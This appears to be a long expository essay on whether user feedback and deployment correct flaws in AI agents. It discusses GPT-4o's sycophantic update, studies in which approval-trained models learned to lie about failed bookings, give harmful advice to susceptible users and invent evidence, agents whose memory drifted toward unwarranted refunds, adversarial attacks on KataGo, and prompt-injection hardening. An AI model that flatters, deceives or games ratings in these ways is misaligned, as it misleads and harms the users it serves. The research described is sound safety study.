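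User ratings push training in the right direction more often when the agent works for the person who rates it. A user whose shopping assistant wastes $60 has good reason to click thumbs-down, if they notice. But people also like some responses that are bad for them, and in 2025 OpenAI released a model that had learned from these preferences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting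 sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift. It did not publish a test of each change alone, so the contribution of the clicks is uncertain.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly favored the update. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

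| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the behavior was unacceptable; late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
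| Friday, May 2 | Published its full account |

User feedback had thus rewarded a fault in both training and the A/B tests, but users also helped expose it. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was monitoring that weekend. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it thanks everyone who spoke up and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. One flattering reply is pleasant, and a person rating it may see nothing wrong, but the pattern becomes obvious over many conversations or when people compare their experiences in public.

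The episode gives some support to the argument that deployment corrects faults, because people recognized this one within three days. However, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and anyone could see the flattery. If a trader costs a few firms $60 each, there will be no public outcry. The correction also came from people at OpenAI rather than from more ratings. They interpreted the complaints, decided that the favorable numbers were misleading and withdrew the model.

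### How much raters favor agreement

People's preference for responses that agree with them varies across datasets, and it is not always a preference for flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used a language model to grade responses in three large sets of human comparisons. The share of cases in which the preferred response agreed more with the user exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in a set from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that were true.

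The difference between groups was largest when users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Voters on Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, the crowdworkers favored it by 3.4, and the Community Alignment annotators disfavored it by 2.3. The groups also saw different conversations and had different instructions, so who the raters were may not explain the whole gap. Still, how a developer collects ratings can determine whether its training data favors or disfavors the more agreeable response.

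Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that correcting users can lower their approval of an assistant without visibly benefiting them. They gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. When users pressed it to change its answers on a test of truthfulness, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for one told to agree strongly. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that they disliked being contradicted more than they enjoyed extra praise. Their finished emails were about equally good in every group.

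### Experiments on training for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Unlike the customer with the discount, these users were worse off because of the mistake, but they rated it well because they didn't yet know about it.

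In a second task, the model acted as a therapist, and some simulated users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and give them harmful advice, while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

Williams and colleagues then tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this could stop the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Adding ordinary safety data to the therapy task had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training set.

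The therapist model recommends opposite things to people with the same problem, but a single preference for high ratings would explain this apparent inconsistency. Training on approval may therefore make a model more coherent, in that its choices increasingly serve one goal, while making it worse for the people it advises. This is a problem for the argument that deployment corrects preferences, because pressure toward consistency does not guarantee which preferences the model will end up with.

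The simulated users are an obvious weakness of this work, and later experiments share it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models learned to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. With one training method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model, a 189% increase from a low base, but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for the other. Misleading sales pitches became slightly more common for both. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail absent from the product description. Real people also preferred a trained model's pitches to those of its untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its appeal was not limited to the simulation.

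In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical London trials and rewarded them for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check every claim. With a stubborn juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not depend on whether an argument was honest. The best compromise combined guidance on acceptable methods, some honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. The penalty required a judge who had the evidence list. Similarly, a shop could penalize unjustified discounts only if someone checked them against the shop's rules.

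### Noise in ordinary feedback

Most users never click a rating, but many react in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies self-distillation to these reactions, with the user's complaint in place of Cursor's inserted reminder. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The training signal for each word of the original reply is

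log P(word | question, complaint) − log P(word | question).

Training makes words with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely. A complaint about a wasted $60 could train the model in the same way, but a customer's thanks for a discount would not indicate that the discount was wrong.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that such reactions were common but hard to use. In the 109 conversations they labeled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare, and some users thanked a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Training on positive and negative reactions alone had mixed results. After training on one collection of conversations, one model's score on a set of difficult tasks fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while a second model's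 score barely changed.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the fault lies largely in how researchers evaluate the results. They had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when the large model fixed a problem only with feedback, an AI judge comparing its two revisions preferred the successful one just 34% of the time. The fix rates also came from an AI judge, which agreed only weakly with human labels on these conversations. The results were much more reliable for errors the researchers had planted, where feedback also helped.

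Only 47.9% of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was personal, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. Li and colleagues separated the two kinds with their "Fix" and "Spec" labels.

Random noise weakens a signal without reversing it. If a fifth of the shop's customers chose between replies by tossing a coin, the share preferring the discount would fall from 90% to 82%, and the gap in scores from 2.2 to 1.5. More data would compensate for this noise, but not for the error of asking customers when the shop's losses are what matter.

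### Experts, delayed ratings and the wait for a new model

A developer can let people see the consequences of an AI's advice before they rate it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as the buyer learning that a television lacks the resolution they needed. Language models gave the ratings during training, but the researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people.

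| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew what they had bought (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one of them left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence that delaying the rating can correct the sign of the feedback when the rater eventually suffers the loss. Delay does not help with the shop's discount, because the customer will be just as pleased a month later.

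For that case, the developer needs raters who don't gain from the mistake, and experts also need the right records. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to manipulate than users, since the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

| Who rates, and when | Unjustified discount | Printer loop |
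|---|---|---|
| The customer or user, at once | Praise | Praise for each exchange |
| The same person, after seeing the accounts | Praise | Complaint |
| An expert who sees one conversation | Complaint, if they know the shop's rules | Probably praise |
| An expert who sees all the trades and accounts | Complaint | Complaint |

Even a correct rating takes time to affect a released model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks. OpenAI's account doesn't include the time between a user's rating and the release it affects. Suppose a developer on that schedule stops collecting ratings four weeks before each release, to leave time for training and testing. A rating would then take between four and fourteen weeks to reach a release, or nine on average. If the rating depended on monthly accounts, those weeks would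 start later. In nine weeks, a trader who makes $60 a day from the agent's mistake would collect $3,780.

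## Fixes made outside the model's weights

A developer that needs nine weeks to release a corrected model may be able to stop a loss within hours by changing the product's instructions, tools, spending limits, filters or, if it has one, its stored memory of past cases. These changes leave the weights as they were, so the model may keep its inconsistent preferences.

### Instructions, limits, filters and earlier versions

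Instructions are usually the quickest thing to change. OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt the day it decided GPT-4o's flattery was unacceptable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often, because a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favored metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses without it. When GPT-5.5 showed the habit too, OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool. The habit is still in the weights, so users who want the goblins back can remove the instruction with a command OpenAI published.

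A firm could likewise tell its purchasing agent to check, before any exchange, whether it has owned the printer before. Anthropic found such procedures among the most effective changes to its office shop. It prompted Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and showed it what it had paid for each item. Better prompts also helped reduce unwise discounts, although Anthropic never trained a model to be a shopkeeper. But the company had also switched to newer models, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so the reduction can't be credited to the prompts alone.

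A spending limit limits losses even if nobody understands the trick. If the firm caps exchange fees at $50 a week, the printer agent can't pay for Friday's exchange, and no other scheme that relies on such fees can take more than $50 a week either. A limit on each purchase is much less effective, because each exchange costs only $20. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets users record such limits in signed files called mandates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) lists price, merchant and refundability among the terms a user can set. All three printer exchanges could satisfy terms like these. The Agentic AI Foundation's newer description, *How does agentic commerce work*, distinguishes "open" mandates, which record the user's limits, from "closed" ones, which record approval of a particular purchase.

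How well an approval step works depends on the approver. In Anthropic's shop, the AI agent Claudius had to get approval from the AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, before treating customers leniently. Seymour refused over a hundred such requests but granted about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots.

A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever fails the check. GitHub Copilot's old filter, for example, hid weak code suggestions without making the model any less likely to produce them. A filter on inputs can catch planted instructions, but it will pass the offers in a money pump because they are ordinary offers. A filter on outputs will also pass all three exchanges if it checks them one at a time, so it needs the firm's ledger to block Friday's exchange.

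Finally, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did in about a day in April 2025. This helps only if the older model lacked the weakness. All 15 models in the study of stock forecasts gave inconsistent probabilities, so there may be no consistent version to return to.

| Fix | How soon it can act | What it blocks | The model's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Within hours | The trades it describes, if the agent obeys | Unchanged |
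| Spending limit | As soon as someone sets it | All spending above the limit | Unchanged |
| Approval step | From the next trade | Whatever the approver recognizes as a loss | Unchanged |
| Filter with access to the ledger | Once someone has written and tested it | Returning to the same goods with less money | Unchanged |
| Earlier version | About a day | Weaknesses the older model lacked | Those of the older model |
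| Memory of lessons | From the next conversation | Situations that resemble a recorded one | Unchanged |

### An agent that keeps a memory of lessons

Most agents run on models with fixed weights because continual updates are costly and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). Several research groups therefore let the agent write down what it learns and look it up later.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on 97 banking tasks. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and makes changes to a database, and succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 documents, which the agent can search. Each agent tried every task four times, and tried all 97 once before repeating any.

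The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The first kept no memory. The second learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and the third also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. The second and third versions wrote lessons into a memory that started empty, and could search it in later conversations.

| Model | Memory | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
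|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | From verdicts only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | From verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | From verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

For Mistral Large, verdicts alone raised success to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without a memory. Each model also did better when it read the other's memory, which suggests the lessons were about banking and not just one model's habits. The stronger model gained from the weaker one's memory because they had solved different tasks.

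The agent learned more from corrections than from verdicts alone, but less reliably. After Mistral Large succeeded at a task, it succeeded on its next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts alone and 65% of the time with corrections.

The three researchers work for The Memory Company and tested their own memory system, Spark. They have released their data and code, so others can check the results. They ran each version of the agent only once, and the feedback it received was always correct, which a real business could not guarantee.

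The agents attempted each task four times, so they might have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that a memory of one model's answers would have been less useful to another. But they did not test new types of task, and the results from first trials suggest that lessons from some tasks helped little on others. By the time the last tasks had their first trial, the memory already held lessons from dozens of other tasks. Yet on first trials, Mistral Large with corrections solved 9 tasks, compared with 6 for the agent without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26, compared with 22. The researchers treat these differences as noise and suggest that the tasks had too little in common for lessons to carry over. Still, the memory seems to have corrected mistakes on particular tasks more than it improved the agents generally.

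### What when-then rules mean for coherence

The lessons in Spark are rules of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". After a failure without a correction, the agent may record only what to avoid. Rules must include product names and amounts word for word, and the agent may not weaken a "verified" rule with exceptions. If two similar situations call for different actions, the agent merges their rules into one with two branches.

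These requirements keep the rules precise but don't make them coherent. Suppose the printer agent used this system, and the firm's staff judged each exchange a success. The agent would store three verified rules: when holding A, pay $20 to swap it for C; when holding C, pay $20 to swap it for B; when holding B, pay $20 to swap it for A. No two of these rules contradict each other, because each covers a different situation, but following all three reproduces the money pump.

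If the verdict came at the end of the week and covered all three exchanges, the agent would store a warning instead, such as "WHEN holding printer A do NOT pay $20 for printer C." That would break this loop but leave a similar one through printers D, E and F. Spark also tries to derive broader lessons from groups of related ones, and might arrive at a general warning against trading in circles. Checking rules in pairs would miss a loop of three, but a developer could treat each rule as an arrow from what the agent gives up to what it receives, and search the arrows for loops.

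Memory can also make an agent easier to exploit. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its behavior on test requests was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an agent stores well-rated episodes, retrieves them when a new case looks similar, and turns what worked in one setting into a broad strategy.

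Shao and colleagues also gave seven models records of past actions and ratings in 40 invented cases. On average, 71.8% of the time, the models chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. Without the records, they never chose such actions. Telling them to treat the records as references and decide for themselves lowered the rate to 51.4%. A customer who talks a shop's agent into a refund and then gives it five stars could therefore make the agent more likely to give in to every later customer, much sooner than retraining would.

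### Whether quick fixes replace retraining

A fix outside the weights may also remove the reason to correct the model itself. As an invented example, suppose a developer pays customers $60,000 a day to cover their losses from a money pump, and retraining the model would cost $500,000. Retraining would pay for itself in just over eight days. But if a filter written overnight stops 95% of the losses, retraining would save only $3,000 a day and take 167 days to pay for itself. By then, the developer may have released another model.

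The substitution argument is that fixes outside the model take the place of changes to its weights. A filter that blocks a trick can also remove the training data that exploitation would have provided, since traders abandon a trick that no longer works. The inconsistency stays in the weights and can cause losses again in any product that uses the model without the filter.

Anthropic's shop fits this argument fairly well, because the company improved its results with tools, procedures and prompts, without special training. OpenAI's goblins fit it less well, because OpenAI changed the prompt but also removed the reward that favored them and filtered creature words out of its training data. The prompt was a stopgap for a model that had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the case doesn't show whether a company would look for the cause of a problem that a prompt had already solved.

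Whether the data disappears depends on the fix. If an instruction or a stored lesson works, the agent never attempts the bad trade, so the log contains no example of the mistake. A limit or filter acts after the model has made its choice, so each blocked attempt is an example of the mistake that cost the customer nothing. Blocked attempts can therefore be better training data than real losses, provided that the developer saves them and has permission to use them.

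### Whether the model or the whole system should be coherent

Defenders of outer fixes can reply that traders deal with the whole product, so the whole product, rather than the model alone, should be coherent. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, reviews ways to escape exploitation without changing one's preferences, such as noticing the pattern and stopping, or resolving in advance to refuse trades. The philosopher David Lewis wrote of the bookmaker in a Dutch book that "you can refuse to do business with him", but thought that a person who had to do so still held contradictory opinions.

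Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes a similar view of people who bind themselves to a plan, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. They avoid the loss by changing which choices are open to them, but this doesn't justify their preferences. By this standard, a spending limit doesn't make an agent more coherent.

A firm that wants to keep its money has less reason to care whether the model itself is coherent. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no theorem requires agents to maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. If so, a product could be safe even though its model is not coherent. Levy doubts that money pumps show cyclic preferences to be irrational. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) identifies psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with sticking to a plan, since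 a person's later self has to cooperate. Software avoids this problem because a payment program can refuse a trade whatever the model prefers.

The best case for judging the whole system is a filter with a fixed price list, like the one described earlier for computing rewards. If v is the listed value of an item, the filter lets a trade through only if

v(item received) − v(item given up) − payment > 0.

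The listed values cancel out around a loop, so no series of trades that pass the filter can return the firm to the same goods with less money, even if the model would accept every exchange in the printer loop. The system is still not fully coherent, because the filter can't make the model accept a good trade that it declines. The protection also covers only listed goods, in products that have the filter.

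Developers can also train outer rules into the weights later. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with helpful prompts in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, much as Cursor trained Composer with inserted reminders. On medical questions, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 59.4% with no prompt, 66.4% with one, and 76.3% after training, without the prompt.

In the text games described earlier, Dong and colleagues found that adding more written lessons eventually stopped helping because the lessons took up too much of the text the model could read at once. Training the model on the lessons then raised scores further. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

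Training a model to behave as it does with the rule in place is a good answer to part of the substitution argument, because a developer can use the fix itself as training material without waiting for more losses. But if a money pump gets around the rule, it will probably work on the trained model too.

### A rule against buying back

Suppose the firm forbids its purchasing agent to buy back an item it has just sold, counting exchanges as sales, and a program enforces the rule. If "just sold" means the last item sold, the rule doesn't stop the printer loop, because on Friday the agent is about to receive A and the last printer it gave up was C. The rule must cover the last two sales to stop a loop of three items, and the last n − 1 sales to stop a loop of n items.

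If the rule covers everything the firm has ever sold, the program blocks Friday's exchange and leaves the firm with printer B and $960. The agent has paid $40 to go from A to B, although it prefers A, so the trader has still exploited it. A rule against accepting any option worse than one already given up would have stopped the agent on Wednesday, when it held C and had paid only $20.

| The trader's scheme | Result under the broad rule | Cost to the firm |
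|---|---|---|
| The loop through A, C and B | Stops before the third exchange | $40, and it holds a printer the agent ranks below A |
| A similar loop through D, E and F | Stops before the third exchange | $40, and it holds an item the agent ranks below D |
| The original loop, but returning another printer of the same model as A | Continues | $60 a round |
| A loop split between two agents with no shared record | Continues | $60 a round |
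| A fee for making no offers | Continues | $20 each time |

The last scheme is a version of what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The trader announces that he will offer to swap A for B at no charge and, if the agent refuses, to swap A for C. If the agent pays him $20 first, he will make neither offer. An agent that plans ahead reasons backward from the last offer. It would accept C, because it prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave it with C, which it likes less than B, so it would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with B, and it would rather have A and $20 less. So it pays $20 to keep a printer that it could have kept for free by refusing both swaps.

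The agent has sold nothing and bought nothing back, so the rule doesn't apply. An agent that considered only one offer at a time would have refused the fee. But planning ahead protects against the ordinary loop, because an agent that foresaw all three offers would stop after the first exchange and keep C.

The rule also prevents some honest, profitable trades. If the firm sells a printer for $200 and could buy it back for $150, the rule makes it give up the $50 gain.

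The broad rule also hides the remaining losses. The ledger check described earlier flags a loss only when the firm ends up with the same goods and less money. The rule keeps the firm from getting printer A back, so the check finds nothing, although the trader has taken $40. This case is the strongest support for the substitution argument, unless the firm saves the blocked exchange together with the two before it.

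The price list would stop all five schemes, as long as it gives printers of the same model the same value. Any loop that loses money must include a trade that fails the test, and the $20 fee fails because the firm receives nothing for it. The filter can test each trade without a record of earlier ones, so splitting the loop between agents doesn't help the trader. Drawing up the list is still the hard part.

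## Retraining on known exploits

Unlike filters and spending limits, retraining changes the system's weights, but it may only correct the recorded cases. The best-documented example is KataGo, a free program that plays Go better than the best human players. Its developer has retrained it several times on positions where outsiders had found ways to beat it.

KataGo is a good test of the argument about deployment because the first four premises hold almost automatically. The program has exploitable weaknesses, and people exploit them. Each game record contains every move and the result, and the developer can train on it without a customer's permission. Only the fifth premise, that the correction spreads beyond the exploited cases, is in doubt.

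### How a weak player can beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned the game mostly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps, called visits. At 64 visits per move it is already superhuman.

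Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network on any position, but could not read its weights. An early version tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule that forbids KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result. They then trained another attacker against the protected program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

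The new attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join up into a ring, which is why the researchers call the weakness cyclic. The attacker then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the attacker is one move from capturing the whole ring, and it loses the game because it loses so many stones. An amateur in KataGo's place could prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

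The cyclic attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% even at 10 million. It was otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs. Its plan was to start a group, let KataGo form a ring around it, and surround the ring. This is simple enough that human experts used it to consistently beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

### Three rounds of retraining

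From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online found other arrangements of the ring, and as Wu added these, the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The original attack stopped working against the network that KataGo released in May 2023. That network beat the attacker in 94.1% of games without using any search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against later networks, starting each one from an older attacker.

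| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Second cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Third cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
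| December 2023 | Third cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Fourth cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Fourth cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attacker and the third cyclic attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. But the cyclic weakness remained, and a developer who tested only the recorded exploits would have missed it. Tseng and colleagues trained the second cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the May 2024 network, and the resulting fourth attacker won 75% of its games.

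The table does not show that KataGo became weaker between December and May, because the attackers differ as well as the networks. The fourth attacker also did better than the third against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the third attacker had stumbled on a narrow version of the strategy that was hard to improve.

The gift attacker exploits a different weakness. It leads KataGo to give up two stones in a position where KataGo would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Wu found that older networks also misjudge these positions, so retraining on rings probably didn't create the problem. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, he explained that the rule almost never affects the best move and that similar arrangements of stones are usually harmless.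 His best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule. Ordinary experience can therefore teach a habit that is nearly always right but that an opponent can exploit by seeking out the exceptions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Retraining once after each exploit is discovered may not be enough, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they first trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the first stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.

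The defense worked against the attackers used in KataGo's training. At 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But the attacker trained after the ninth defense won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that attacker took 26% as much computing as training the defender, though the defender's total includes the computing used to train all the attackers it had trained against.

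Two other attackers had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. With 5% and 9% of the defender's computing, they won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, and further training brought little improvement. The nine rounds therefore made the program harder to beat when it searched deeply. They may also have reduced its ordinary skill, since the unprotected network from the start of the experiment beat the final defender in 66% of their games.

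Over the nine rounds, the defensive training took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Correcting a known exploit takes little compute compared with finding the next one. This favors learning from deployment, where exploiters do the searching themselves. A developer that had received the same attackers from outsiders would have needed about 31 GPU-days per round, for training alone, instead of about 600. However, an exploiter who has found one trick has little reason to look for others, so the developer gets one variant at a time.

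### Why KataGo did not learn the general pattern

All the attackers in the nine-round experiment used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to counter one ring can counter nearly all of them, but KataGo could master one variant and still lose to the next.

Wu attributes this to the number of variants and their rarity. A ring can be large or small, and it may or may not enclose a protected empty space. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group may be closer to or further from capture. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of ring. Few of them come up when KataGo plays against itself, and what it learns about ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. An attacker needs only one or two that KataGo misjudges, and retraining on those leaves the others uncorrected.

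Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighboring areas of the board and so might fail to recognize a long ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, the design used in language models. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attacker. They think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

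KataGo has kept changing since these tests. In May 2026, the project was still asking volunteers to donate computing power for training, and that summer it released its own transformer network. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that this network plays more strongly and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is progress in ordinary positions, but the earlier transformer also had the cyclic weakness, so the new design alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone. Finding out would require training an attacker against the new network.

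### Lack of skill and inconsistent preferences

Losing at Go is a failure of skill. KataGo plays to win in every game, and it loses to rings because it misjudges which positions lead to a win. This is closer to the ignorance of a shopkeeper who sells metal cubes below cost than to a preference cycle. The third attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo had 65,536 search visits instead of 4,096 to work out the consequences of its moves, which supports this reading.

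The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. These results form a cycle in who beats whom, but no player in it has cyclic preferences.

KataGo is therefore evidence about how far the effects of retraining on exploits spread, and only indirectly about preferences. Money pumps might be easier to learn from, because a program can generate endless examples and check them by addition. Go has no such simple test for whether a ring of stones is safe. But the danger to a ring also seems simple to a person, and KataGo failed to learn it from many examples. Only experiments that train models directly against Dutch-book losses or similar inconsistencies can settle the question.

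### How developers retrain language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents use a similar cycle to counter manipulation, especially prompt injection. They gather attempts from real attackers, human testers and models built to attack, then reward the agent for resisting them. This is called adversarial training.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the agent in the company's web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent, and let it try each attack in a simulator first. When the attacker finds a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for improvements to the surrounding safeguards. By December 2025, the company had released one agent retrained this way to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also imitate techniques that it sees outsiders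 using and feed them into the same process, which comes close to the correction through exploitation that the argument requires. The company did not report how many days passed between discovery and release, or how often new attacks succeed against the retrained agent. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Outside testers can take part in the same kind of cycle. The UK AI Security Institute probed prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again.

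According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 failed one sixth as often on the hardest test of direct prompt injection as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early automated attacker had discovered a class of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6, and several other models came out between those two. Corrections of this sort seem to take months to reach their full effect, as they did with KataGo, although the Atlas update shows that a developer can also retrain and release a single agent.

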